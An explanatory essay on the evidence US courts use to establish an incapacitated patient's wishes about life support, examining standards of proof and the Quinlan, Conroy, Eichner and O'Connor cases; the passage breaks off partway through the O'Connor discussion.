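# What evidence establishes an incapacitated person's wishes

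## What has to be proved, and to what standard

When dementia, a brain injury or unconsciousness leaves an adult unable to make decisions, someone else has to consent to surgery or refuse it, choose where she lives and pay her bills. American courts that rule on such a person's medical treatment try, where they can, to reach the decision she would have made herself. Because they can't ask her, they rely on evidence from other people or from what she left behind, such as something she said to a sister, a form she signed, or the way she dealt with doctors for forty years.

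People who speak for an incapacitated patient may misremember her wishes or mistake their own preferences for hers, and some stand to inherit from her. In *Matter of Conroy* (Schreiber, 1985), a nephew wanted doctors to remove the feeding tube of his 84-year-old aunt, Claire Conroy. The Supreme Court of New Jersey concluded that he had no real conflict of interest, based on evidence about both relatives' finances and the history of their relationship. For wills, states prohibit oral testimony about a dead person's intentions, according to LSU Law's *The U.S. Supreme Court’s Ruling*, because the dead cannot contest it and because courts had found that it invited fraud and family conflict. A patient who will never speak again cannot contest such testimony either.

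### Capacity, and two ways of deciding for someone

Incapacity, which older cases call incompetence, is the inability to make the decision at hand. A patient may lack capacity, as Schreiber defined it, because she cannot understand the information, cannot evaluate the options or cannot communicate a choice. Capacity is specific to each decision, so even if a court has already declared a patient generally incompetent, a judge must still consider whether she can decide about this treatment. At least two doctors who have examined her in person should give evidence, and there must be "clear and convincing" proof that she lacks capacity and will not regain it. She keeps the right to decide for herself until this is proved.

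A surrogate is someone who decides for an incapacitated person: a relative, a court-appointed guardian or conservator, or an agent she chose in advance. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to decide as she would have, given her beliefs and dislikes, however odd they may look to others. Under a best-interests approach, the surrogate asks what would be good for her. Courts turn to this approach mainly when nobody can establish what she would have chosen.

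Substituted judgment and the patient's best interests often lead to the same decision, but they conflicted in the case of Delores Heston, a 22-year-old Jehovah's Witness who reached a New Jersey hospital severely injured and in shock. Her faith forbade blood transfusions, and a transfusion would save her life. Almost any view of her interests favored giving the blood, but a surrogate using substituted judgment would have had to refuse it if Heston held to her church's teaching as firmly as other Witnesses do. The Supreme Court of New Jersey approved the transfusion in 1971. According to Schreiber, the court reasoned in part that hospital staff in an emergency can hardly tell whether a patient's refusal is firm and competent. That reasoning concerns proof and doesn't settle what the doctors should have done had they been sure of her answer.

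### Evidence, weight and certainty

Arguments over an incapacitated person's wishes often confuse three questions. Suppose a daughter testifies that her mother, watching a hospital drama ten years ago, said she would never want to live on a machine. The judge first has to decide whether to hear this testimony at all. The remark may be hearsay, a statement made outside court that a witness repeats to prove that it was true, and rules of evidence exclude some hearsay. If the judge does hear it, she must then decide how much weight it deserves, which lawyers call its probative value. A passing comment about a television character may have very little. Finally, she needs to know how convinced she must be by all the evidence before she lets doctors turn the machine off.

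These questions are easy to confuse. A court can give a remark little weight because it was casual, but that is not a reason to exclude it. A judge may also think it quite likely that the mother would have refused treatment and still rule against the daughter, because the law in that state requires stronger proof.

American law has three main standards of proof. Burger (1979) described them for the US Supreme Court in *Addington v. Texas*, a case in which a mother had asked Texas to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The ordinary civil standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim is more likely true than not. It applies to typical disputes over money between private parties. Burger reasoned that society has little stake in who wins these disputes, so the parties can share the risk of error about equally. In criminal trials the state must prove guilt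 beyond a reasonable doubt, which places almost the whole risk of error on society. Clear and convincing evidence is the standard between these two. Courts had used it for accusations of fraud, for deportation and for stripping people of citizenship, where someone stood to lose more than money.

The Court put civil commitment in this middle group. Burger thought a bare preponderance of the evidence was too weak to justify locking a person up, because a mistaken commitment would harm the individual much more than a mistaken release could harm the state. He thought proof beyond a reasonable doubt was too much to expect of psychiatry.

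The standard of proof affects both how many mistakes courts make and which kind. Suppose ten families each ask a court to end a relative's treatment, with evidence that makes it 60 per cent likely that the relative would have refused it. A court using the preponderance standard grants all ten requests, and about four patients lose treatment they would have wanted. A court that requires clear and convincing evidence denies all ten, and about six patients stay on treatment they would have refused. The stricter standard leads to more mistakes in total, so it makes sense only if ending treatment wrongly is a good deal worse than continuing it wrongly. People who disagree about the standard largely disagree about how much worse it is.

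Burger acknowledged that nobody knew how much the wording mattered in practice. He knew of no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three standards of proof, and he suspected that they understood the middle one least. He kept it anyway, partly because a higher burden of proof makes the decision-maker more aware of how serious the decision is.

Courts must also decide who has to meet the standard of proof. In Addington's case the burden fell on the state, because the state wanted to confine him. In treatment cases it has usually fallen on whoever asks for treatment to stop. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), Rehnquist recounted how Missouri's highest court had turned away the parents of Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state after a car accident. The Missouri court held that they had no authority to end her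 artificial feeding without clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted it withdrawn. The U.S. Supreme Court let that requirement stand, chiefly because nobody can reverse a death that results from a mistake. Her parents lost even though nobody had shown that she wanted to go on, so the burden of proof can decide the outcome by itself. When it falls on those who want treatment to stop, patients stay on treatment if they never spoke about the subject or if their remarks were too vague to count for much. Schreiber similarly wrote that if courts must err when the evidence is equivocal, they should err towards preserving life.

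### Karen Ann Quinlan

The modern case law begins with *In re Quinlan* (Hughes, 1976), a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court decision that left most of these questions unanswered. According to the opinion, Karen Ann Quinlan stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods on the night of 15 April 1975, for reasons that remained unclear. She was 22 by the time the court ruled, and she depended on a respirator and a feeding tube. The doctors who examined her agreed that she was in a persistent vegetative state; she was not brain dead. She blinked, cried out and had cycles of sleep and waking, but she was unaware of anyone around her, and no treatment could restore her awareness. Her neurologist, Robert Morse, declined to disconnect the respirator because he believed that medical standards forbade it.

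Her father, Joseph Quinlan, reached his own view only after months of indecision and talks with his parish priest. He asked the courts to make him her guardian, with express power to end the treatment. Her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor, the state and the lawyer representing her interests all opposed him. The trial judge refused to authorise withdrawal. He made Joseph Quinlan guardian of his daughter's property, which was trivial, but appointed a stranger as guardian of her person because he feared that anguish would distort her father's decisions about her care.

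There was some evidence of her own views. Witnesses recalled several conversations about other people who were dying on machines, and said she had been firm that she would not want her own life prolonged that way. The state's attorney general argued that the trial judge should not have admitted this testimony. Hughes did not decide whether it was admissible hearsay, because he found the remarks "remote and impersonal" and too weak as evidence for the court to discern her choice from them.

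It went on to find that she had a right to refuse. Hughes had no doubt that if she could wake briefly and understand her condition, she could lawfully choose to come off the respirator, even if that meant death. He based this right on the constitutional right of privacy, and reasoned that the state's interest in keeping a patient alive weakens as the treatment becomes more invasive and the prognosis worsens. He distinguished Delores Heston's case on this basis, since doctors could apparently restore her to full health. Although the patient before him could not make the choice herself, Hughes thought it would be wrong to let her right lapse merely because she was unconscious. He concluded that the only practical way to preserve it was to let her guardian and family give "their best judgment" as to whether she would exercise it.

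In form this is substituted judgment. Yet the court had just set aside the most direct evidence of her views, and it did not tell the family what other evidence to use or how sure they had to be. Presumably they would draw on their lifelong knowledge of her. Otherwise, Hughes relied on other people's preferences. He reasoned that society should accept the family's answer because the overwhelming majority of its members would make the same choice for themselves or for those closest to them. That may well be true, and it is a reasonable guess about a patient one knows nothing about, but it does not show whether Karen Quinlan belonged to the majority. Schreiber later described the decision as one that required "a showing sufficient to demonstrate her wishes", but such a requirement is hard to find in Hughes's opinion.

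Joseph Quinlan became guardian of his daughter's person, with power to choose her doctors. The checks the court set out mostly concerned her medical outlook. If guardian and family agreed, and her attending physicians concluded there was no reasonable possibility of her returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", the physicians were to consult an ethics committee at the hospital. If the committee agreed with the prognosis, the physicians could withdraw the respirator, and nobody involved would face civil or criminal liability. Hughes hoped the committee would also catch relatives or doctors with unworthy motives. But he did not ask it to find out what the patient had wanted, and he rejected routinely asking a judge to confirm such decisions as "impossibly cumbersome".

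Nine years later, in *Conroy*, the same court said it had been wrong to disregard Quinlan's remarks to friends. The mistake probably did not harm the Quinlans, since her remarks agreed with the family's judgment. It would have mattered more if a patient had told her friends to keep her alive whatever happened, and her family remembered her wishes differently.

### Why the cases concern life support, and how far they reach

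Families settle most questions about an incapacitated relative without a judge. Life support is an exception, mainly because hospital staff have had reason to fear acting on a family's word. In the *Quinlan* case, the prosecutor and the attorney general maintained that ending treatment would be criminal homicide. The U.S. Supreme Court reported in *Cruzan* that hospital employees refused to honour the parents' request to end treatment without court approval, so a family in that position had to sue or give up.

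Medicine had also made the problem much more common. Julius Korein, a neurologist who testified for Joseph Quinlan, recalled that such patients used to die because doctors could not give them enough calories intravenously; newer high-calorie tube feeding could keep them well nourished for years. Courts were also willing to rule after the patient had died. Claire Conroy died with the tube in place while her case was on appeal, but the judges decided it anyway because patients like her often die during litigation and the question would otherwise keep going undecided.

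The fullest judicial discussion of how to prove an absent person's wishes comes from a setting in which one possible mistake is fatal and the alternative is to continue as before. The judges limited their rulings, Hughes to "the particular circumstances presented by this record" and Schreiber to elderly nursing-home residents with severe and permanent impairments and about a year or less to live.

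Decisions about money follow partly different rules, which are not always less strict. The common law has long separated guardianship of a person from guardianship of her property, so the trial judge in *Quinlan* could appoint Joseph Quinlan guardian of his daughter's property but not of her person. Private disputes over money ordinarily require only a preponderance of the evidence. But the rule on wills limits what a court may hear more strictly than anything in *Quinlan* does, even though only property is at stake.

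A demanding standard of proof suits everyday decisions even less. A woman who cannot weigh the risks of surgery may still be able to say which room she prefers, in which case no one has to prove her wishes. If she cannot say, and her son guesses wrong, he can usually move her back. Leaving things as they are also does not always protect her the way it does in medical decisions. A surrogate who waits for clear and convincing evidence before selling her shares or paying her mortgage may cause her to lose her house.

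## Claire Conroy: three tests for three strengths of evidence

*Quinlan* left open what evidence a family should consult about an incapacitated relative's wishes. The same court took up that question in the case of Claire Conroy, who was conscious and had left little evidence of her wishes.

### The patient and her nephew's testimony

Schreiber called Conroy's life rather cloistered. She worked for a cosmetics company from her teens until her early sixties, never married, had very few friends, and lived in one house from childhood until she entered a nursing home. Her three sisters, to whom she had been very close, were dead, and her only surviving blood relative was her nephew, Thomas Whittemore. In 1979, after she began having spells of confusion, a court declared her incompetent and made him her guardian, and he placed her in the home. She could still walk, talk and follow directions then.

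In July 1982 Conroy went into hospital with a high temperature and dehydration, and doctors found gangrenous ulcers on her left foot. Two surgeons recommended amputating the leg to save her life. Whittemore refused, and she survived without the operation. During the same stay her doctor, Ahmed Kazemi, saw that she was not eating enough and ran a feeding tube through her nose to her stomach. Her carers later tried twice to feed her by mouth again, but she could not swallow enough to live on.

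By the trial in early 1983, she was 84 and lay in bed in a semi-fetal position. She could not speak. She had heart disease, diabetes and bed sores, and her left leg was gangrenous to the knee. But she was awake, and her eyes sometimes followed people in the room. She could scratch herself, and she had pulled at her bandages and the tube. She moaned occasionally when nurses moved or fed her, and sometimes smiled when someone combed her hair. Kazemi and another doctor, Bernard Davidoff, agreed that she was neither comatose nor vegetative and that her mind would probably never improve. Neither could say with confidence whether she felt pain. They expected her to die of dehydration in about a week without the tube. Davidoff would have removed it with the family's consent, but Kazemi thought that would be unacceptable medical practice.

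Whittemore wanted the tube out because he believed his aunt would never have let anyone put it in. He had known her for more than fifty years, and he based his argument mostly on how she had behaved. She feared doctors and, as far as he knew, had never visited one before 1979. When she had pneumonia, nobody could bring a doctor in, so Whittemore's wife, a registered nurse, tried to get her through it. His wife once got her to an emergency room, where "as foggy as she was she snapped out of it" and would not sign herself in. He said that she and her sisters had wanted only to have their bills paid and die in their own house.

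The testimony is consistent, but little of it concerns anything like a feeding tube. Staying home with pneumonia does not show that she had considered being unable to swallow for the rest of her life. The emergency-room story is the most vivid evidence and the only example of her refusing care at a hospital, but by Whittemore's own account she was already foggy, so she may have lacked capacity at the time. Whittemore's refusal of the amputation adds nothing to the proof, because the decision was his. His reason for it is also uncertain. According to Schreiber, he was confident that she would not have wanted the operation, but according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Chancery Division's *In Re Conroy* (1983), he believed that it was not in her best interests.

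### Two courts that decided without her wishes

Judge Stanton tried the case in the Superior Court of New Jersey, Chancery Division. He saw Conroy in person, heard two days of testimony and ruled the next day that Whittemore could have the tube removed. He accepted that she had "scorned medicine", but found that she had never clearly indicated what she wanted. He therefore relied on her condition, concluding that her life had become impossibly and permanently burdensome to her. He also thought a nephew's views perhaps somewhat less relevant than those of a spouse, parent, sibling or child. That distinction fits this case badly, though it may be sensible as a general rule, because no closer relative was alive and Whittemore had known her for half a century.

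Conroy died on 15 February 1983, before anyone could act on the ruling. Three judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed it that July in *In Re Conroy* (1983). They noted that nobody claimed Whittemore was mistaken about what his aunt would have asked for. But they thought a guardian's substituted judgment could end treatment only for incurable and terminally ill patients who were brain dead, irreversibly comatose or vegetative, and that a feeding tube was hardly medical treatment at all. They feared that a wider rule would let doctors, relatives and judges decide whose quality of life was too low to preserve. Under the judges' rule, the strength of the evidence of a conscious patient's wishes makes no difference, so Whittemore would presumably still have lost if Conroy had left a signed refusal of tube feeding.

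Schreiber, writing for six of the seven justices of the state's Supreme Court, rejected this. He reasoned that Conroy could have had the tube withdrawn if she had capacity, whatever her prognosis, because the right to refuse treatment does not depend on a person's quality of life. She kept that right when she lost capacity. He borrowed a comparison with wills, which courts carry out even though the dead never see anyone receive their bequests. He also treated tube feeding as medical treatment, equivalent to a respirator. Conroy's wishes therefore mattered again, and the court had to decide how they could be proved.

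### Which evidence counts, and for how much

Schreiber's subjective test allows a surrogate to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment when "it is clear that the particular patient would have refused" it in the circumstances. What a reasonable or average person would choose is irrelevant. He listed several forms that proof of a refusal might take:

- A living will. New Jersey had no statute on these documents, although Somers (1986), in *In Re Conroy*, counted twenty-one states that had passed such laws since 1976. Schreiber treated a living will as relevant evidence whether or not it was legally binding.
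- An oral directive to a relative, a friend or someone providing health care.
- The appointment of a proxy, for example by a durable power of attorney, which stays in force after the person loses capacity. An appointment shows whom she trusted and may reveal nothing about what she would choose.
- Her reactions to treatment that other people received. Schreiber's example was Brother Fox, a member of a Catholic religious order, who had discussed the *Quinlan* case and said he would not want extraordinary means used on him.
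- Her religious beliefs and the tenets of her religion.
- A consistent pattern in her past decisions about her own medical care.

The list is open-ended and allows any other information that bears on the patient's intent. Schreiber also dealt with the hearsay objection that Hughes had left undecided. New Jersey's rules of evidence had an exception for statements that reveal a person's existing state of mind, and Schreiber held that it covers what patients say or write about their reactions and desires. He relied partly on New Jersey cases that had admitted dead people's oral statements about what they meant to do with their property, so the bar on oral testimony in disputes over wills evidently has exceptions. The court now regretted disregarding Karen Quinlan's remarks to her friends. Schreiber called them "certainly relevant" but did not say how much they proved.

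Under Conroy, the probative value of a person's past statement or action depends on how long ago it was, how consistent the person was, how much thought she had given the matter and how mature she was. If someone young and in the peak of health makes an offhand remark about not wanting to live in a certain condition, that remark is not, by itself, clear proof twenty years later that he would want treatment withheld. A carefully considered position might be clear evidence if the person held it for years, preferably in writing, or acted on it in comparable circumstances.

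Schreiber added specificity as a factor for both spoken and written statements. A person may say over dinner, or sign before witnesses, that she does not want "heroic measures" if her condition is "hopeless". A surrogate may not be able to tell from those words what to do about a feeding tube for a woman who is demented but awake. Schreiber advised people who write advance directives to give details of the impairments and the forms of treatment they would find tolerable.

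By these measures, Quinlan's firm and repeated remarks had some value as evidence, but she was young and healthy when she made them. It's hard to say whether they were clear proof, because Schreiber did not rank the factors or explain how to weigh one against another. His opinion offers little guidance to a judge who has to choose between a thoughtful letter from fifteen years ago and a casual remark from last month.

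The subjective test requires medical information as well as evidence about the patient's past. The surrogate must know at least as much about her medical situation as a patient with capacity would want to know before deciding, including her prognosis with and without treatment, the pain involved either way, the alternatives, and the humiliation and dependence she is likely to face. This makes sense if the aim is to predict her decision, because someone who knows that she hated hospitals but not what the feeding tube is doing to her can't say how she would have weighed the two.

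### When the evidence is not clear

Schreiber recognised that many people never settle the question or speak of it only in general terms. He wrote that it would be "naive to pretend" that a surrogate was carrying out these people's own decisions. Siegal (1986), in *In re Conroy*, praised the court for admitting this and contrasted the ruling with two Massachusetts cases in which she thought judges had pretended otherwise. Joseph Saikewicz had been profoundly intellectually disabled all his life and could never have formed a view about chemotherapy, yet the court claimed to decide as he would have done. Earle Spring had once had capacity, but there was virtually no evidence of whether he would have declined dialysis.

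Under the subjective test alone, patients who had never made their wishes clear would have stayed on treatment however much they suffered. Schreiber did not want to rule out a humane decision for someone in prolonged pain, so he added two best-interests tests, based on the state's traditional power to protect people who cannot protect themselves.

| | Subjective | Limited-objective | Pure-objective |
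|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the patient would have refused | Clear | Some trustworthy evidence | None |
| Burdens of life with treatment against its benefits | No separate weighing | Burdens markedly outweigh benefits | Burdens clearly and markedly outweigh benefits |
| Pain | Matters as far as it would have mattered to her | Unavoidable, and expected to last as long as she lives | Recurring, unavoidable and so severe that treatment would be inhumane |

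The trustworthy evidence for the limited-objective test can take any of the forms already listed. Informal comments about other people's illnesses can be enough, even if they are too vague, casual or remote to count as clear proof.

Both objective tests use the same calculation. The surrogate starts with the pain and suffering the patient will undergo if treatment continues, then subtracts the pain she would probably feel if treatment stopped, taking account of how long that pain would last. The surrogate weighs the result, the net burden of her life with treatment, against any physical pleasure, emotional enjoyment or intellectual satisfaction she can still get. In a tube-feeding case the subtraction may be large, because removing the tube could cause a last week of painful thirst, but it would be much smaller if she would soon lose consciousness. Schreiber also wanted to know whether drugs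 or other measures could reduce the pain while treatment continued.

Together, the tests let evidence of suffering make up for missing evidence of wishes, but only in steps. If one patient's family can almost prove that she would have refused treatment, and another patient's friend recalls a single believable remark, both patients fall under the limited-objective test, and both must be in unavoidable pain before anyone can stop treatment. The first family's stronger evidence makes no difference unless it amounts to clear proof.

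Schreiber restricted this weighing in several ways. Nobody may consider the patient's personal worth or social utility, or the value of her life to other people. He thought that wider powers to judge other people's lives would create an "intolerable risk" for isolated and defenceless people with disabilities. A dim prognosis or limited functioning does not by itself show that the patient isn't enjoying the life she has left. If she had said that she wanted to be kept alive in spite of any pain, treatment must continue even when the pain is severe. He required only that she had expressed this wish, not the clear proof he required for a refusal, so a casual remark may count for more when it favours treatment than when it opposes it.

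That asymmetry fits his instruction to err towards preserving life when the evidence is doubtful, whether it concerns the patient's wishes or her physical or mental condition. A surrogate who cannot tell whether she is in pain must therefore treat her pain as unproven.

### Conroy's own record

Whittemore's testimony failed the subjective test. Schreiber acknowledged that Conroy had scorned medicine and tried to refuse admission to hospital. But Conroy had also let her nephew's wife nurse her through several illnesses, and nobody had established whether that care included drugs or other treatment. If it did, Conroy may have objected more to doctors and hospitals than to medicine. The evidence was still enough for the limited-objective test, which requires less proof of the patient's wishes.

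Handler, the seventh justice, disagreed with the majority about the testimony. He thought nobody knew whether Conroy would have wanted to forgo the treatment, and that she belonged with the patients who had left no reliable indication of their wishes. He summarized Whittemore's testimony as being only that his aunt never saw a physician or received medical treatment before she lost capacity. That summary leaves out the emergency room and the wish to die at home, so the majority's reading is fairer. But the disagreement shows that the phrase "some trustworthy evidence" is loose. Stanton had found no clear indication of her wishes, the parties in New Jersey's Appellate Division had not disputed Whittemore's account of them, and the justices divided over whether his evidence met even the lowest threshold.

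Schreiber thought that the guardian should have looked further into Conroy's ethical, moral and religious beliefs. A Catholic priest had testified that removing the tube would be morally acceptable, but testimony about what the church permits did not establish what Conroy, a Catholic, believed herself. In more than eight decades in the same house, she had probably spoken to people other than her nephew about medical treatment, her values or her goals in life. Schreiber suggested asking how she had responded to her sisters' illnesses and deaths, and what she had said about not wanting to be in a nursing home.

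These questions are good because they don't depend on her having foreseen a feeding tube. Someone who watched a sister die slowly in hospital may have said a good deal about it. But Conroy's sisters, who would have known most, were dead, and she had few friends. A private person leaves less evidence than a talkative one even if her views are just as firm, so under the subjective test she can remain on treatment she would have refused.

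The medical evidence was even thinner, and neither objective test could be met without it. Conroy moaned during some feedings, which might have been a reflex or a sign of discomfort. She pulled at the tube, but perhaps not deliberately. Kazemi gave contradictory views on whether her contracted legs hurt her. The nurse who ran the home said staff had to restrain her to keep the tube in place, but nobody asked how the restraints affected her. Nobody had investigated other ways of feeding her, such as a tube directly into the stomach or an intravenous line. Her capacity for pleasure was just as unclear, since she smiled and scratched with no consistent connection to what was happening around her.

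A neurologist might have explained some of these reactions, but Stanton had turned down an offer to call one because he thought he had heard enough. Both doctors had testified that removing the tube could or would cause a painful death, at least until she lost consciousness. Schreiber cited medical writers elsewhere in his opinion who doubted that dehydration distresses dying patients, but on this record the prospect of a painful death counted against removal. The record did not contain much evidence of any pain except the pain that stopping treatment would cause.

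The court reversed the judgment against Whittemore and held that a guardian could sometimes remove a feeding tube from a patient like his aunt. But it also held that he had not proved enough to remove hers. Had she been alive, he would have had to explore all these matters before deciding.

### Who may use the tests, and under what supervision

Schreiber limited the ruling to nursing-home residents who fit what he called the Claire Conroy pattern. These patients were old, severely impaired and expected to die within about a year, and they had lost capacity and were unlikely to regain it. He expressly left open the cases of severely deformed newborns, adults who had never had capacity, and mentally alert quadriplegics who no longer wanted to live. Later cases, including *Peter* and *Jobes*, dealt with patients outside the pattern.

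Schreiber gave a legal and a practical reason for the restriction to nursing homes. Special state statutes governed them, and they largely lacked the supervision that Hughes had relied on in *Quinlan*. Citing reports by a US Senate subcommittee from the mid-1970s, he described residents with an average age of 82, more than half of whom had no living parents, siblings or children. Doctors visited rarely and briefly; Kazemi saw Conroy about once a month. The subcommittee had also collected many accounts of neglect and cruelty. Few homes had an ethics committee, so often nobody would notice if a guardian or doctor misjudged a patient's condition or had a bad motive.

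The court therefore created its own procedure. A judge must first find that the patient lacks the capacity to make this particular decision and that her guardian is suitable to make it, based on how well he knows her and whether he has a conflict of interest. Anyone who thinks treatment should stop then notifies the ombudsman, a state official who investigates the abuse of elderly people in institutions. The ombudsman must treat every notification as a possible case of abuse. Two doctors independent of the home and the attending physician confirm the patient's condition and prognosis. The guardian then decides whether one of the tests is satisfied, and both the attending physician and the ombudsman must agree. Participants who follow the procedure in good faith face no civil or criminal liability.

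Under either objective test, the patient's spouse, parents and children, or her next of kin if she has none of these, must also agree. Schreiber did not require this under the subjective test, presumably because a relative should have no veto over a choice that was clearly hers. The requirement would have added no protection for Conroy, since her guardian was also her only family.

Under the majority's scheme, the guardian ordinarily weighs the evidence of a patient's wishes instead of a judge, and the ombudsman and the attending physician check his conclusion. The court's remarks about remoteness, consistency and thoughtfulness are therefore mainly instructions to a layman, often a relative, who may be recalling the patient's words himself. Siegal thought the procedure so demanding that it severely limited the right the court had just recognised. Somers wanted families and doctors to make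 these decisions without litigation or judicial interference. The scheme goes some way towards that, but it involves the ombudsman, a state official who starts by assuming that something may be wrong.

### Handler's objection

Handler objected that both objective tests made pain, in effect, the only thing that mattered. He did not attack the subjective test, which he thought could not apply to Conroy. He argued that the objective tests would rarely permit anyone to stop treatment, because doctors could already control the pain of nearly all dying patients. He cited a hospice that reported complete success in more than 99 per cent of cases. When patients were in pain, carers often could not measure it in someone who could not speak, as the Conroy trial had shown. On this record, Conroy would have died with the tube in her body whichever objective test the court applied.

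He also thought pain was the wrong measure. Some people dread dependence on others as much as pain, or more. Others care most about privacy when strangers have to handle their bodies, or would not want machines to keep them alive at the most rudimentary level. The objective tests do not allow life-sustaining treatment to be stopped for such a patient if she is comfortable.

In place of these tests, Handler proposed that the surrogate weigh several medically established facts together. The patient should be terminally ill and close to death, with permanent loss of conscious thought and irreparable failure of at least one major organ or bodily system. Pain and extreme physical deterioration, such as ulcers, gangrene, infection and incontinence, would be highly relevant but not decisive. Handler denied that this amounted to judging a patient's social worth. He pointed out that Schreiber had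 told surrogates to gather evidence about humiliation, dependence and loss of dignity, so the majority must have thought such things could be investigated.

Handler was probably right about how the tests would work, and Schreiber partly conceded this when he wrote that surrogates would frequently find them difficult to satisfy. Siegal agreed with Handler that pain was too narrow a basis. But Handler's alternative does not clearly fit Conroy, the patient he wanted to help. He described her as unconscious, and Stanton had found that she had no cognitive or volitional functioning. But both doctors had testified that she was not comatose, Davidoff called her awake, and the nurse had seen her smile. If the nurse was right about what the smile meant, Conroy might have failed Handler's requirement of lost consciousness too.

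The objective tests are for patients whose own views are unproved. The best argument for the majority's narrow focus on pain is that almost everyone considers severe and unending pain a burden, so a surrogate can weigh it without knowing much about the patient. But whether it is degrading to be washed and turned by nurses depends on the patient. Some people would find it unbearable, and others would be glad of the company. For patients whose views are unknown, Handler proposed relying on the factors that "generally and normally shape basic human moral values", which is close to Hughes's assumption that Karen Quinlan would have wanted what most people want. This would treat most people's preferences as the patient's own interests.

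The fact that pain is easy to control can also support the majority. If drugs can make a patient comfortable, the humane response to her pain is to give her the drugs. The remaining question is whether a comfortable life with very little awareness is itself a harm to her, and the majority did not trust guardians to judge this for isolated people in badly supervised homes. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division had observed that Conroy differed little from many other bedridden nursing-home residents. Any factor that justified ending her treatment could therefore apply to many other people, few of whom had relatives to speak up for them. Schreiber preferred to "move slowly" and hoped the legislature would produce a fuller scheme. A patient who cares more about dignity than pain can also protect herself by saying so clearly while she has capacity, because the subjective test then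 applies and does not require her to be in pain.

This defence works better for the pure-objective test than for the limited-objective test, under which the surrogate does know something about the patient. Whittemore knew that his aunt would not have doctors in the house and wanted to die there, which had little to do with pain. If she was comfortable, that evidence could have no effect, however trustworthy it was. The court could have let such evidence help decide which burdens to count. Dependence would then have counted heavily for a woman who had kept away from doctors until she was about eighty, but only lightly for someone who had always liked being looked after. Schreiber did tell surrogates to consider humiliation and dependence under the limited-objective test, but he allowed them to stop treatment only if the patient was also in unavoidable pain.

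## Brother Fox and Mary O'Connor: considered statements and casual remarks

New York had no counterpart to Conroy's two objective tests. From 1981 until 2010, its highest court, the Court of Appeals, let families end life support only if the patient had made their wishes clear while they still could. A case could therefore depend on how judges understood a few remembered sentences. In two rulings seven years apart, the court applied the clear and convincing standard to what patients had said and reached opposite results.

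### Brother Fox

Joseph Fox, the Catholic brother whom Schreiber used as an example in *Conroy*, had belonged to his order, the Society of Mary, for 66 years. In 1979 he was 83, in excellent health and living in retirement at Chaminade High School, which the order ran. He got a hernia from moving flower tubs in the school's roof garden, and during the repair operation his heart stopped. Lack of oxygen left him in a vegetative state on a respirator. Father Philip Eichner, the school's president, asked the hospital to remove the respirator, but the hospital wanted a court order. Fox's ten nieces and nephews, his only surviving relatives, supported Eichner, but the District Attorney opposed him.

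Fox had discussed this very situation. According to *Eichner v. Dillon* (Wachtler, 1981), the religious community at Chaminade formally discussed the Quinlan case in 1976 as part of its mission to teach Catholic moral principles. Its members noted that the Pope had accepted ending extraordinary life support when a patient had no reasonable hope of recovery, and that church officials in New Jersey had classed Karen Quinlan's respirator as extraordinary. Fox agreed, and said he would want none of "this extraordinary business" in those circumstances. He repeated this view shortly before his operation.

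The District Attorney argued for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the patient would die. Wachtler thought that standard inappropriate when the aim was to carry out the patient's stated intentions, and he required clear and convincing evidence. He found the proof compelling because Fox had thought carefully about the subject, his religious beliefs supported his conclusion, and he was old enough to understand what he was saying. Nobody suggested that the witnesses had any motive except respect for Fox's wishes. Wachtler therefore called Fox's statements "solemn pronouncements and not casual remarks made at some social gathering". He also saw no need to speculate about whether the statements covered the respirator, since what happened to Fox was "identical" to what had happened to Quinlan.

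The second statement is weaker evidence than Wachtler made it sound. He wrote that Fox had again rejected such measures if his condition was hopeless. Mollen's opinion for the intermediate appeals court, *In re Eichner*, gives the testimony in more detail. Francis Keenan, a priest of the order, recalled Fox saying, "Well, why don't they just let us go? I want to go." Out of context, that is vaguer than much of what Mary O'Connor later said. It helps to show that Fox had not changed his mind, because Keenan connected it with the community's discussions of Quinlan, but the 1976 statement is the main evidence of his wishes.

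Mollen's court would also have allowed substituted judgment for patients who had never made their wishes known. The Court of Appeals removed that part of the ruling. Because Fox had made the choice himself, it saw no need to decide whether someone else could make such a choice for a patient.

The court decided the case of John Storar in the same opinion. Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months and was dying of bladder cancer. He needed regular blood transfusions, which he disliked, and his mother, who visited him almost every day, wanted them stopped. Wachtler thought it unrealistic to ask what Storar would have wanted if he had ever had capacity. He treated Storar as a child in law, and a parent may not refuse lifesaving treatment for a child. He compared the transfusions to food because, although they could not cure the cancer, they kept Storar from bleeding to death and let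 him carry on with his usual activities. Jones, dissenting on this point, relied on the trial court's findings that staff had recently had to tie down Storar's arm and that the transfusions made his pain worse. After the ruling, a New York patient who had left no evidence of her wishes generally had to stay on treatment, even if her family knew her well.

### Mary O'Connor's remarks

Mary O'Connor had left a good deal of evidence about her wishes. She was a 77-year-old widow, severely demented after a series of strokes, and by June 1988 she could no longer swallow. Westchester County Medical Center asked a court for permission to feed her through a tube in her nose. Her daughters, Helen Hall and Joan Fleming, objected. Although the hospital had brought the case, the daughters had to prove what their mother wanted.

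She had seen more of serious illness than most people. Mangano (1988), in *Westchester County Medical Center, Matter of*, recounted that she had worked at Jacobi Hospital, first as an emergency-room clerk and later as director of purchasing for its laboratories. She looked after her husband for two years before he died of cancer in 1967, and she helped to care for two brothers who died of cancer in the 1970s. Three witnesses testified about her views: the daughters, both practical nurses, and James Lampasso, a friend and colleague from Jacobi. They recalled remarks from a period of seventeen years:

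- In 1967, after her husband went into hospital, she told Hall that she would not want to live once she was unable to look after herself and decide things for herself.
- In about 1969 Lampasso told her that his father, who was dying of cancer, did not want artificial life support. She agreed wholeheartedly. She said that she would never want to be a burden or lose her dignity, and that nature should take its course.
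- In similar conversations up to 1973 or 1974, she told Lampasso that it was "monstrous" to use machinery to keep people alive if they were not going to get better.
- In late 1984 her stepmother died of cancer and she went into hospital herself with heart failure. Once home, she told Hall that she "would never want any sort of intervention any sort of life support systems".
- At Christmas that year she told both daughters that she wanted no life support of any type if she became ill and unable to care for herself.

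Fleming described the conversations as less than solemn. The subject came up when the family was together, perhaps because of something on the news. None of the three witnesses had heard O'Connor mention artificial feeding, or say that she would refuse treatment even if she would die painfully without it. Both daughters said at the hearing that they did not know what she would choose in that case.

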